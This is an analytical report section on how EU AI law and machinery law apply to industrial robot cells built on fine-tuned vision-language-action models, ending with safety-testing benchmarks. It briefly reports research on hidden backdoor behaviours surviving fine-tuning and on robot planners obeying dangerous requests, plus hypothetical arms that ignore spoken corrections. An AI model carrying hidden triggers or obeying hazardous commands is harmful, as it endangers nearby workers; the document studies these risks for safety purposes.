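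The European Commission defends a relative computing threshold because the same modification takes more computing on a larger model. It accepts that few modifications reach the threshold today and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. The threshold is a reasonable measure of effort, but it indicates little about safety. Training on three hundred demonstrations in which no hand is in the tray can determine how the arm behaves around a worker, yet it takes very little computing.

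An integrator can become a provider in one other way, without training the model. Suppose a developer supplies a general-purpose model only outside the EU and clearly rules out its use in the EU. If an integrator builds that model into a cell and sells the cell in the EU, the Commission regards the integrator as the model's provider. Integrators should therefore check the licence of the vision-language model as well as that of the VLA.

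| Party | Provider of a general-purpose model? |
|---|---|
| Developer of the vision-language model | Usually, if training took more than 10^23 operations |
| Developer of a VLA that outputs only movements | Probably not |
| Developer of a VLA that also answers in words | If the VLA is general enough, and the developer either trained all of it or added more than a third of the original computing |
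| Integrator that fine-tunes on a few hundred demonstrations | No |
| Integrator that builds in a general-purpose model whose developer has excluded the EU | Probably, even without fine-tuning |

Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but they have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then. The later deadline presumably applies to Google's PaliGemma, which Physical Intelligence was using in 2024.

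### When is a robot cell high-risk?

The Act's rules for systems are much stricter if a system is "high-risk". For AI in a machine, the main test has two conditions, and both must hold:

1. The AI system is a safety component of the machine, or is itself a product under machinery law.
2. The machine, or the AI system if it is the product, has to undergo a third-party conformity assessment.

The Act also lists sensitive uses, including critical infrastructure and employment (Ahmadi and Haas, 2026). Sorting brackets is not on the list, but using the cell's cameras to score the worker's assembly speed might be. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) explains that even a listed use can fall outside the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

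The first condition changed in July 2026 with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Act already had two ways for a component to count as a safety component. Either it fulfils a safety function, or its failure or malfunctioning endangers people or property. Legislators kept both but worried that the definition was unclear and would make too many systems high-risk. They made three changes:

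- **Safety function.** A component now has one only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. The system's provider determines that purpose.
- **Exclusion.** AI does not qualify if people use it solely for "non-safety related aspects" of automation, convenience, quality control and similar purposes.
- **Counter-rule.** Whatever the exclusion provides, AI qualifies if its failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety.

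The VLA in the example cell has no safety function, because the integrator installed it to sort and deliver parts. The counter-rule overrides the exclusion for automation here, even though the exclusion seems to fit, because an arm that puts sharp brackets where people put their hands can hurt someone. The counter-rule does not mention property, so the exclusion would be more likely to cover an arm that could damage only the parts it handles.

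It is less clear whether the bracket case involves a "failure or malfunctioning", since the arm does exactly what the integrator taught it to do. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) suggest that it does, since they include incorrect outputs and hazardous control decisions. One of their examples is an AI system that, like the arm, can do its job well and still injure someone. It decides where a farm machine sprays chemicals. Its purpose is to use the chemicals efficiently, but it may be a safety component because it might not adequately account for people nearby.

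### Does a safety-rated layer take the model out?

If the safety-rated layer reliably stops the arm whenever a hand is in the tray, the integrator could argue that a mistake by the VLA would not endanger anyone. Whether this argument works depends on whether one judges the VLA alone or as part of the finished machine.

The Commission's draft supports judging the finished machine. Under the draft, AI is a safety component only if its failure would endanger people "in the product context", and not just in theory. In another example, AI that adjusts the combustion in a household gas appliance to save energy is a safety component "if the product is designed in a way" that a failure could lead to carbon monoxide, an explosion or a fire. The AI would presumably not be a safety component if an independent shut-off reliably prevented all of these. By the same logic, a VLA can fall outside the definition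 if the machine has a good enough safety-rated layer.

But the layer around the model has to cover every serious hazard the model can create. The tray sensor does not protect against a bracket left edge up in an empty tray. As long as that can happen, the VLA's failure endangers people, so the VLA is probably a safety component under the AI Act despite the layer. It can be one even though it is not one under machinery law, because the Commission treats the AI Act's definition as independent of those in other laws.

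The cell still isn't high-risk because it doesn't meet the second condition, since a cell with conventional safety functions needs no outside assessment. The layer therefore keeps the model out of the high-risk category mainly by removing the need for that assessment, and it would do so even if it left a serious hazard uncovered.

| AI in the cell | Safety component under the AI Act? | Third-party assessment? | High-risk? |
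|---|---|---|---|
| VLA that sorts parts, with every serious hazard covered by the layer | Probably not | No | No |
| Same VLA, but it can leave a bracket edge up | Probably | No | No |
| VLA that the integrator relies on to hold still near hands | Yes | Depends on whether a frozen model is "self-evolving" | Depends on the same question |
| Frozen learned hand detector that stops the arm | Yes | Depends on the same question, unless another rule requires it | Depends on the answer |
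| Learned hand detector that keeps learning in use | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The hand detector almost exactly matches the Commission draft's example of a safety component in machinery, a vision system that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop. Whether the detector is high-risk under the AI Act therefore depends partly on the unsettled meaning of "self-evolving" in machinery law. If a court decides that frozen models don't evolve, the detector may need no outside assessment, and then it would not be high-risk.

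For certain listed machines and safety components, machinery law lets a manufacturer assess its own product only if it follows harmonised standards (European standards that the EU has officially recognised) covering all the relevant requirements. The Commission counts these products as meeting the second condition even if the manufacturer does so without a notified body, reasoning that a manufacturer may choose a procedure but not its own risk category. A frozen hand detector on that list could therefore be high-risk however "self-evolving" is interpreted. An assessment that the law requires only for other reasons, such as radio interference, does not meet the condition.

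The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, before the Omnibus became law, so details may change. Ahmadi and Haas advise manufacturers to classify borderline cases early, such as functions that fall between assistance and safety-critical control. For a VLA, the integrator would be wise to record whether the model's mistakes can still hurt someone separately from whether an outside party has to check the cell, because only the first answer is much help in making the cell safer.

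### The move to Section B

The Omnibus made a larger change to machinery by moving it from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, which lists the product laws that matter for the high-risk test. The Act's requirements for high-risk AI apply directly to products in Section A, such as toys and lifts. For products in Section B, such as aircraft, the requirements reach manufacturers through the sector's own law.

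For high-risk AI in machines, only a few parts of the Act now apply:

- Article 6(1), which contains the two-part test.
- Article 60a, a new rule under which member states may allow tests in real-world conditions.
- Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws and set transitional rules.
- The rules on regulatory sandboxes, where authorities supervise trials of new systems, but only once machinery law contains the AI requirements.

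The limit applies only to systems that are high-risk under the two-part test. The example cell's VLA is probably not high-risk, so, oddly, the Act's general provisions still apply to it, including the duty to support "AI literacy". The integrator and the factory must both take measures to help staff understand the system, though they don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. At the bench, that could mean teaching the worker that the arm may not react to the word "wait". The move also does not affect the duties of general-purpose model providers or the duties for listed uses such as employment.

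The requirements themselves have to come back through machinery law. The Commission must adopt delegated acts, which are detailed rules that it makes under powers from the legislators, to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These have to reflect the AI Act's rules on:

- risk management, data, documentation and record-keeping;
- human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
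- quality management and the keeping of logs;
- monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

The list leaves out Article 25, on cooperation between firms in the supply chain. The acts must provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council each have two months to object, and either can extend that by another two, so the Commission needs to finish by about spring 2028.

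For a fine-tuned model, the AI Act's rules on data could matter most. If the VLA is high-risk under the present test, the Act requires its training, validation and testing data to meet quality criteria, including that the data represent the conditions of use. An integrator would then struggle to justify using 300 demonstrations that show no human hands to train a robot for a bench where people reach into the tray all day.

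### What governs cells sold before August 2028

Machinery law already governs these cells, through the Directive now and the Regulation from January 2027. Until the delegated acts apply, the integrator does not have to meet the AI Act's specific requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on training data. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, stresses that the Regulation's essential health and safety requirements still apply in full during this period.

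Manufacturers can already use standards written for the AI Act. If a high-risk system complies with them, authorities will presume that it meets the AI requirements in machinery law, until machinery law has its own AI standards. As of December 2026, this presumption has very little practical value because those AI requirements and most of the standards do not exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and are still developing the rest.

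It is also unclear whether existing designs will be exempt from the new requirements for machines. Under the AI Act, a manufacturer that has sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. But that grace period covers duties under the AI Act, and the new requirements for machines will be part of another law, so the Commission would have to provide a similar grace period in the delegated acts. Even then, an integrator that fine-tunes different weights for each customer might struggle to show that two cells are the same model with an unchanged design.

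### Was the move a good idea?

Legislators justified the move mainly by the overlap between the two laws. EUROGIP gives the example of a machine with a vision system that detects people. Its manufacturer might have needed one conformity assessment for the AI component under the AI Act and another for the whole machine under machinery law, but should need only one under a single framework. On this view the requirements still exist but have moved, and *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an explanatory page on the amendments, describes the protection as "relocated". EUROGIP is more cautious and notes that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

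The move may simplify compliance less than it seems to, because the AI Act already let manufacturers add AI risks to their existing risk and quality management. The European Commission argued in its May draft that they could comply with both laws "within a single compliance framework". Manufacturers also still need to know both laws, since they have to use the AI Act's definition of a safety component to find out whether the new machinery requirements apply to them.

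Opponents object to both the process and the result. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the German occupational safety body KAN, the amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. Ståhl and Romani say the wait for the delegated acts leaves workers in limbo. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague, so the emergency brake never engages. Nobody can tell whether the sensors or the training data were at fault, because the system kept no record. They accept that manufacturers can rely on the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but point out that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

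They also fear that narrowing the definition of "safety component" further could remove systems such as AI-supported braking from the high-risk category. The current definition should cover their forklift's braking system, because its purpose is to prevent injuries. Whether the system is high-risk would still depend on the assessment condition.

The critics' complaint about timing is partly about a separate decision to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in products. These rules were originally due to apply by 2 August 2027, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 August 2028 for every sector, including those that stayed in Section A. The same date would have applied to machinery if it had stayed there, so moving it out takes away little before August 2028.

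The greater risk comes after that date, when the requirements will apply under Section A without further legislation. Manufacturers of machines, which fall under Section B, will have no AI-specific requirements of this kind until the Commission adopts them, and it could be late or adopt weaker ones. Legislators set a firm deadline to avoid such a gap, but the deadlines for standards were missed, which shows that this kind of work can easily run late.

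The delegated acts would probably not cover the VLA that delivers the bracket, even if they were strict and adopted on time. They will apply only to AI that is high-risk under the two-part test, and the example cell does not meet that test because nobody outside the integrator's firm has to assess it. To cover that VLA, legislators would have to change the assessment condition or add cells like this one to the machines that need outside assessment.

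## What must the model's developer tell the integrator, and what do developers supply?

EU law requires integrators to assess the whole robot cell but gives them almost no right to information from the developer of the VLA inside it. The AI Act has two rules on passing information down the supply chain. Article 53 covers general-purpose models, and most VLAs probably don't qualify. Article 25 seems not to apply to robot cells at all since the July amendment. Integrators therefore depend mostly on contracts and on what developers choose to publish, which includes a good deal about what their models can do but very little about how the models behave near people.

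### Article 53: documentation for those who build on a model

The provider of a general-purpose model has to prepare documentation for firms that build the model into AI systems, and keep it up to date. It must give those firms a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. An annex sets out the minimum contents:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it can go into;
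- the licence, acceptable-use policy, release date and means of distribution;
- the architecture, the number of weights, and the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- the tools and instructions needed for integration, and how the model interacts with other hardware and software;
- the type and origin of the data used for training and testing, and how the provider selected it.

The list does not include test results. A provider could therefore describe a limitation in general terms ("may misjudge unusual scenes") and argue that it has complied. An integrator could reply that nobody can understand a limitation without knowing how often it causes problems. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) supports the integrator. It treats the duty as proportionate to what the downstream firm needs to meet its own legal obligations, and concludes that providers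 should state whether, and under what conditions, their model suits high-risk uses.

In the example cell, this duty probably falls on the developer of the vision-language model, whose documentation would describe how the model handles images and text. The VLA's developer knows how the arm behaved in tests but probably has no duty under Article 53, because its model outputs only movements.

An open release reduces the duty further. The provider does not have to prepare the documentation if its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and if it publishes the weights and information on the architecture and use. The largest models, which the Act treats as carrying systemic risk, do not get this exemption. Exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, for which, as *Governance-as-Code* (2026) notes, the Commission has issued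 a template. The exemption makes sense for facts that anyone can read off a published model, such as its architecture, but less sense for limitations, because an integrator cannot find out from 3 billion weights which failures the developer saw in testing.

Some newer robot models may fall under Article 53. NVIDIA's GR00T 2 predicts future camera images as well as movements, according to *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Huxiu. The Commission treats generating video from text as one sign of a general-purpose model. It is unclear whether predicting a robot's own camera view counts, but NVIDIA has more reason to check than a developer whose model outputs only movements. If GR00T 2 does qualify, an open release could still exempt NVIDIA from the documentation duty.

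### Article 25: agreements and known failure modes

Article 25 contains two information-sharing duties for high-risk AI systems. In July 2026, the European Union strengthened both and made breaches punishable by a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

One duty applies when the role of provider passes from one company to another. Suppose a firm sells a camera system for counting parts, and a lift maker adapts it to keep the doors from closing on people. If that makes the system high-risk, the lift maker becomes its provider. The original firm must still cooperate, and the amended text now spells out what this includes where relevant:

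1. technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance;
2. information about known limitations and failure modes;
3. targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The second item would be the most useful part of the Act for an integrator, but the original firm is exempt from the whole duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A cautious firm can add that to its terms of use at no cost.

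The duty also applies to AI systems, whereas a file of weights is a model, so a VLA developer could argue that it never supplied a system. A download that includes the code to run the model looks more like a system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) attributes such confusion to two open questions: where a model ends and a system begins, and how much change creates a new one. It proposes definitions to answer the first question and leaves the second open.

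The provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool or component for it must also make a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The original 2024 list did not mention models by name. The amendment added them, which removes one argument that the duty does not cover them.

Components that a supplier makes public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. An open VLA that only moves an arm probably counts as a component, so its developer would not need an agreement with anyone, but the developer of an open vision-language model inside it would. As with Article 53, the law requires more of the company further from the robot.

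A developer cannot realistically negotiate with everyone who downloads its model, so Article 25 lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, recommend voluntary template contract terms. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* cites two existing templates, one from a Commission-supported group of public procurement specialists and one from the Society for Computers & Law. An integrator could start from these but would have to add terms for robots, such as tests with people in the arm's way.

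### Why Article 25 seems not to reach robot cells

Article 25 is not among the few articles of the AI Act that still apply directly to high-risk AI in machines, and it is not on the list of articles that the Commission's delegated acts under machinery law must reflect.

On a plain reading, the maker of a high-risk robot cell will have no right under Article 25 to a written agreement or a list of known failure modes, even after August 2028. A lift maker will have a right to both, because lifts stayed in the part of the Act where its rules apply directly. Neither the Commission nor a court has confirmed this interpretation.

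The wording suggests that legislators left out Article 25 deliberately. When they amended aviation law in the same regulation, they referred only to Articles 8 to 15, the requirements for the system itself. For machinery they also named four more articles, on quality management, logs, monitoring and incidents, so they evidently considered what else to include. They may have left out Article 25 because a duty on a model's supplier would fit badly where the new rules will go. The delegated acts will add health and safety requirements to an annex of the Machinery Regulation, which sets out how manufacturers must design and build their products.

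The Commission could, however, require manufacturers to obtain certain information before they use somebody else's model, because the delegated acts must ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and a manufacturer can't properly assess a model it knows little about. This would help integrators in negotiations, since a developer that refused to provide the information would lose customers, but the legal duty would still fall on the integrator.

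If an integrator used the cell's cameras to score how fast the worker assembles machines, the scoring system could be high-risk under the Act's separate list of sensitive uses. Article 25 would then apply to it from December 2027, and the integrator could demand an agreement with the scoring model's supplier. Because of the gap, the integrator could not demand one with the supplier of a learned hand detector that keeps the arm from injuring the same worker.

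The omission makes no difference for the VLA in the example cell, because the cell is probably not high-risk and Article 25 would not apply anyway. It matters for cells whose safety functions use machine learning, because their integrators will probably have to meet data and documentation requirements that they can satisfy only with the developer's help.

### Who documents the fine-tuned weights?

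The integrator uses far too little compute in fine-tuning to become the provider of a new general-purpose model, so nobody has to document the fine-tuned weights under Article 53. Any documents the original provider had to write describe the model as released.

Under *Governance-as-Code*, a company that builds on someone else's model passes on the provider's documentation for the original training data and documents the layers it controls itself, such as the fine-tuning data. This division is sensible because an integrator cannot describe billions of web images it has never seen. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) adds that whoever builds an AI agent on a general-purpose model has to obtain the provider's documentation and account for the model's known limitations in its own risk management.

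Both papers deal with general-purpose models in systems that the AI Act covers directly. For the example cell, the integrator's duty comes instead from machinery law, which requires technical documentation for the whole cell. The integrator can describe its 300 demonstrations, training settings and tests, but for the original VLA it can only copy what the developer has published.

Neither set of documents covers what fine-tuning changed. The developer can document how the original model behaved, and the integrator can document how the fine-tuned one behaves, but describing the change requires running the same tests on both. If the developer doesn't supply a test procedure, the integrator has to invent one.

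### What Google DeepMind supplies

Google DeepMind publishes "model cards", short documents on how a model works, what it is for and how it performed. Two of its cards from July 2026 cover models that an integrator might combine. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes a VLA that runs on the robot's own computer. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) describes a vision-language model that reasons about scenes and plans tasks but answers in text.

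| | On-Device 2 (moves the robot) | ER 2 (reasons in text) |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Selected "trusted testers" | Online, under Google's terms of service |
| Intended use | A general base for tasks on two-armed robots | Spatial reasoning, planning, detecting success |
| Restrictions | None on the card beyond limited access | No safety-critical use |
| Known limitations | Unfamiliar tasks; robots with many joints | A reference to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash |
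| Safety tests | Collision rates, motion quality and unfamiliar conditions, without figures | Gains on several benchmarks, with results published elsewhere |
| Advice on testing after fine-tuning | None | None |
| Notice of changes | "Model cards may be updated" | The same |

The On-Device card gives precise figures for how well the model learns to control new robots. On one new type of robot, the success rate rose from 24.4% to 75.6% as Google DeepMind added training time, while the previous version reached 33.3%. On another, it rose from 6.7% to 53.3%. The model needs fewer than 200 examples to adapt to a new robot, according to Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*.

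The card is much vaguer about safety. Google DeepMind measured collision rates on "specific physical embodiments" but does not name the robots or give the rates. It is reassuring that the developer considered collisions, but an integrator cannot use this in a risk assessment without knowing how often the arm hit something, what it hit, and whether any of the tests involved a person.

Google DeepMind advises protecting people in layers: a reasoning model to judge whether an action is sensible, conventional controllers to avoid collisions and limit force, and hardware-specific safety mechanisms. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others should cover. This advice is good and agrees with the safety standards, but it leaves the integrator to find out where the VLA fails.

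The two cards' guidance on the reasoning layer is hard to reconcile. Google DeepMind recommends an "embodied reasoning" model for the VLA's high-level safety, and ER 2 is its current model of that kind. But the ER 2 card forbids safety-critical uses, including any area where safety protocols are vital and "a malfunction could reasonably foreseeably lead to death ...". A bench where a robot arm puts down sharp brackets beside a worker seems to fit that description.

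An integrator could reconcile them by using the reasoning model as an extra check and never relying on it for protection. ER 2 could then warn that a bracket is standing edge up in the tray, but the integrator could not cite that warning as the reason the worker is safe. Even this may breach the terms, which restrict where the model is used as well as what it is used for. An integrator should get a written answer from Google on whether the terms allow this use before building such a cell.

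To assess ER 2, the integrator also has to collect the documents its model card refers to: the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for limitations and training data, the release post *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) for test results, a technical report for the newer safety evaluations, and work on Gemini Robotics 1.5 for the risk analysis. Some of these describe a different model from the one the integrator would use.

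New versions follow quickly. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced the family's main VLA on 30 July, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced its successor on 10 November. If a model runs on the integrator's own computer, the integrator can keep the old version. If it runs on the developer's servers, the developer may eventually withdraw that version, and the integrator then has to test the cell again. Neither card commits Google DeepMind to advance notice or describes how it would tell users about a fault it discovered later. It could at least write to all of its testers, since the group is limited.

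### What NVIDIA supplies

NVIDIA advises retesting GR00T N1.7 with data from the intended use, and the two Google cards contain no equivalent advice. But NVIDIA supplies the underlying vision-language model "as is", so the integrator should not expect a warranty for that part.

NVIDIA's next model, GR00T 2, may leave integrators with even less evidence of their own. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) introduced it at a robotics conference on 9 November, and NVIDIA described it on 1 December as an open model. 易 reports that the company planned to release the weights, code and adaptation method during December. In NVIDIA's tests on 50 tasks that were new to the robot, GR00T 2 succeeded in 40% of attempts without any demonstrations and in 95% after five demonstrations per task, which took less than three minutes to record.

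This would make the example cell much cheaper to set up. But an integrator that records 300 demonstrations might include a hand in the tray by accident, while one that records five almost certainly won't. Nearly everything the arm does around people would then come from the original training, which included about 403,000 hours of video of people at work and 23,500 hours of remotely controlled robots. The integrator would therefore need to know more about the original training data than if it had added more of its own.

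### A survey of 324 models

Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, whose survey ranks robot control on five levels, also checked how well developers' publications meet the needs of industry. Two of the three work at Siemens, which builds and uses industrial automation. The team first reviewed 125 works on industrial robotics and grouped the requirements they found into eleven areas, such as safety, real-time performance and cost. They then derived 149 criteria from these requirements and applied them to 324 models that can handle objects.

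That required 48,276 yes-or-no decisions, which a language model, GPT-5.1, made. For each decision, it received one paper and one criterion in a new session, and it had to quote its evidence and answer "no" if the evidence was unclear. The run took more than five days.

An expert rated three of the papers by hand, and GPT-5.1 agreed with 96.6% of those 447 decisions. The error rates are more informative than overall agreement, because the expert answered "no" so often that a program that always answered "no" would have agreed with 93% of the decisions. GPT-5.1 missed 22.6% of the criteria that the expert considered met and accepted 1.9% of those the expert rejected. Scores for models that meet many criteria are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

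The best model, Gemini Robotics 1.5, met 12% of all criteria. Safety and compliance was the weakest area:

| | All 324 models | 50 highest-rated |
|---|---|---|
| Met at least one safety criterion | 3.4% | 22% |
| Average share of safety criteria met | 0.3% | 1.9% |

Both percentages in the first row come to 11 models, so every model that met any safety criterion was among the top 50. The highest safety score was 22%, for Sirius-Fleet, which tries to predict abnormal situations and lets human experts intervene. The expert and GPT-5.1 both rated three papers and gave each the same safety total: one criterion for Gemini Robotics 1.5, and none for OpenVLA or π0.

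For the criterion on reacting safely in real time, GPT-5.1 found relevant text in 81% of the papers but judged that only one model met it. The survey found no clear improvement over the years in any of the eleven areas.

These results show what research papers demonstrate, which may differ from how safe the robots are. A developer may have run tests that it left out of the paper, and some criteria require near-certainty, which no paper could show. Several criteria also cover the software and safeguards around the model, which are the integrator's job. But an integrator that downloads an open model often has little besides the paper and the model card, so the survey fairly measures how much help it gets with safety.

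### What the integrator still lacks

For the bracket hazard, the integrator would need answers to specific questions. The On-Device 2 card is a useful comparison because it describes a current VLA that its developer expects others to adapt.

| What the integrator needs | Why it matters for the bracket | What the card provides |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with a person in the way of a task the model can already do | To find out whether the original model ever held back | The names of some measures, without results |
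| Specific failure modes and how often they occur | To include them in the risk assessment | Two general limitations |
| How often people and hands appear in the robot data, and what the robot does there | To decide which demonstrations to add | "images, text, and robot sensor and action data" |
| Which training methods preserve cautious behaviour | To choose which weights to change | Nothing |
| A safety test to repeat after each fine-tune | To compare the new weights with the original | Nothing |
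| Notice of faults found after release | To stop or correct cells already in use | No commitment |

Some of these gaps are easier to fill than others. A developer that has measured collision rates could already publish them, with a description of the robots and tests. Counting the hands in thousands of hours of recordings would take more work, though another AI model could do much of it. The question about training methods may have no good answer yet, because researchers still disagree about which weights to freeze even when they measure only task success.

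Developers also have reasons to withhold detailed failure rates, which could help competitors, put off customers and serve as evidence in court. A rate measured on one robot can also mislead an integrator that uses another, which may be why Google DeepMind limits its claims to specific hardware. But suppliers of conventional parts face similar concerns and still provide this kind of information. In the example cell, the arm comes with assembly instructions and a certified tray sensor comes with a safety manual, while the model that decides where the bracket goes comes with a model card.

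## At which step would a failure introduced by fine-tuning be caught?

In the example cell, conventional safeguards would reliably stop only the failures that break a limit on speed, force or position. Most others would be found only if somebody thought to test for them, or after they had happened. Four cases show the difference. They assume that the bench also has a hot plate for warming bearings and that deliveries include cans of degreasing solvent.

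- The arm moves too fast near the worker. Whoever recorded the demonstrations worked quickly because nobody was at the bench, and fine-tuning taught the arm the same pace.
- The arm puts a can of solvent on the hot plate because a worker told it to.
- The arm ignores a spoken correction. The worker says "further from my hand", and the next bracket comes down in the same place.
- The arm drops a part when it sees a high-visibility vest. In the developer's original data, people in such vests were usually there to take something from the robot, so the model learned to let go. Fine-tuning did not remove this habit. The factory's assembly workers wear grey, so the problem appears only when a maintenance technician walks past.

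| Step | Who does it | What it looks at | Too fast | Solvent | Correction | Vest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Model developer | Original weights on its own robots | No | If it tests hazardous requests | If it tests corrections | If it tests vests |
| Validation after fine-tuning | Integrator | Fine-tuned weights, mostly task success | If it logs speed | If someone tries the request | If someone tries one | Unlikely |
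| Risk assessment | Integrator | Hazards of the whole cell | Yes | If it lists the can and the plate | Yes, as a reason not to rely on speech | The dropped part, not its cause |
| Safety-rated layer | Integrator installs it | Speed, force, position | Stops it above the set limit | No | No | No |
| Outside assessment | Notified body | Learned safety functions | None in this cell | None in this cell | None in this cell | None in this cell |
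| Acceptance test | Factory operator and integrator | Performance on the real line | If they measure speed | Unlikely | If someone tries one | Unlikely |
| Monitoring in use | Factory operator | Stalled runs, safety stops, complaints | Yes | Unlikely | Workers notice | Perhaps, as it happens |
| Incident reporting | Operator, integrator, authorities | Injuries, some near misses | Afterwards | Afterwards | Afterwards | Afterwards, without an obvious cause |

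The order is approximate, because the integrator has to start the risk assessment before it chooses safeguards and revise it as the design changes.

### Tests before release

The developer cannot test the weights that will run in the cell, because they don't exist yet, but it can test the tendencies that an integrator inherits, such as whether the original model obeys hazardous requests. Li and colleagues describe SafeAgentBench, a set of 750 simulated tasks on which leading systems refused as few as 10% of dangerous requests. One of these requests, to put bread on a stove and turn the stove on, resembles the solvent case. The benchmark tests systems that plan tasks in words, so a VLA could do better or worse, but a similar test would still give the developer an early warning.

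The developer is also best placed to find the vest problem, because it can search its training data for people in vests and check what the robot does next. But it would need a reason to look for vests among thousands of other details, and ordinary task tests would not provide one. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) shows that a hidden behaviour in an original model can survive fine-tuning on clean data while success on normal tasks stays almost unchanged.

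### What the integrator's validation misses

After fine-tuning, the integrator runs the model in the cell and usually counts how often it finishes the job. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, measured how much such a count can hide. They ran 24 robot models on two existing sets of simulated tasks, one on tabletops and one in kitchens, and checked each run against eight kinds of safety rule. Among other things, the rules limit contact force to 200 newtons, the tilt of a carried object to 15 degrees, and the movement of nearby objects to 5 millimetres. These are some of the tabletop results:

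| Model | Runs that succeeded | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 69.4% | 77.4% |
| π0 | 93.9% | 77.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 94.2% | 72.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.6% | 77.6% |
| VLA-Adapter | 97.6% | 82.0% |

GR00T N1.7 succeeded far more often than OpenVLA but also broke the rules more often. All fifteen models with a tabletop success rate above 90% broke a rule in 18% to 28% of runs. In the kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of each model's successful runs included a violation. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the most kitchen successes but ranked sixth of nine for safety.

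These percentages depend on where the team set the limits, and simulators measure contact forces imperfectly. The rankings changed little when the team moved the limits moderately. In a small trial on a physical arm, 4 of 26 successful runs (15%) were unsafe, but with so few runs the true share could be between about 6% and 34%.

The force-limit violations typically lasted no more than 200 milliseconds. Someone watching the arm could easily miss them, so an integrator also needs force readings. Some tasks also seemed to make violations more likely. On 26 of 58 tasks, even the safest model broke a rule in some of its successful runs, and on one task every successful run by every model broke one. If the same happens in a real cell, changing the layout, for example by moving a tray, may work better than more training.

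A model could pass this benchmark and still have all four failures. The scenes contain no people, and none of the eight rules covers speed or heat. The integrator therefore has to add its own checks. It can log the arm's speed, put a dummy hand in the tray, test dangerous requests with an empty can and a cold plate, and give corrections while the arm is moving.

How soon a verbal correction takes effect depends partly on a setting that the integrator controls. If the arm carries out a full one-second chunk of 50 commands from π0 before the model takes new input, the correction has to wait until the chunk ends. The integrator can instead have the arm carry out only the first five commands before the model computes new ones, as Ma, Liu and Zhu did in *FailureSpot* (2026). That removes most of the delay but doesn't help if the model ignores the correction.

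Any comparison with the original model also has to allow for how seldom that model gets to work. The overall violation rate is a product:

violations per run = (share of runs in which the robot engages with the task) × (share of those runs with a violation)

Suppose the original model engages with the task in 40% of runs and breaks a rule in 45% of those, or 18% of all runs. If fine-tuning raises engagement to 80% and lowers the share of engaged runs that break a rule to 35%, the model breaks a rule in 28% of all runs. The worker is at greater risk because the model engages more often, even though it is less likely to break a rule each time it does.

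*MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark that checks robot movements against formal safety rules, fine-tuned three models on demonstrations with safety annotations. All three then broke the rules less often in runs where they engaged with the task. But across all runs, the violation rate fell only for π0.5, from 22.3% to 17.5%. It rose from 16.7% to 23.8% for π0 and from 16.8% to 37.3% for SmolVLA, because those two models engaged with the task about twice as often. An integrator should report both violations per attempt, which show whether training made the model's attempts safer, and violations per shift, which matter more to the worker.

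### Does safety training survive fine-tuning?

An integrator could start from a model whose developer has already trained it to avoid harm. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, made an early attempt at such training, unconnected with the similarly named benchmark. They used constrained reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards for completing tasks but has to keep its safety violations within a budget:

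maximise J(π) subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ b

Here J(π) is the expected reward of policy π, c is the cost of taking action aₜ in situation sₜ, and b is the budget. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later costs less weight. In simulated household tasks, the method improved safety by 83.58% and task performance by 3.85% over the previous best method.

The budget applies to the average, so a policy could in principle meet it and still cause a rare, serious accident. Zhang and colleagues report that their method also made severe incidents much less common. They found that the safer behaviour held up under unfamiliar conditions, but no one appears to have published a test of whether SafeVLA stays safer after the kind of fine-tuning an integrator does.

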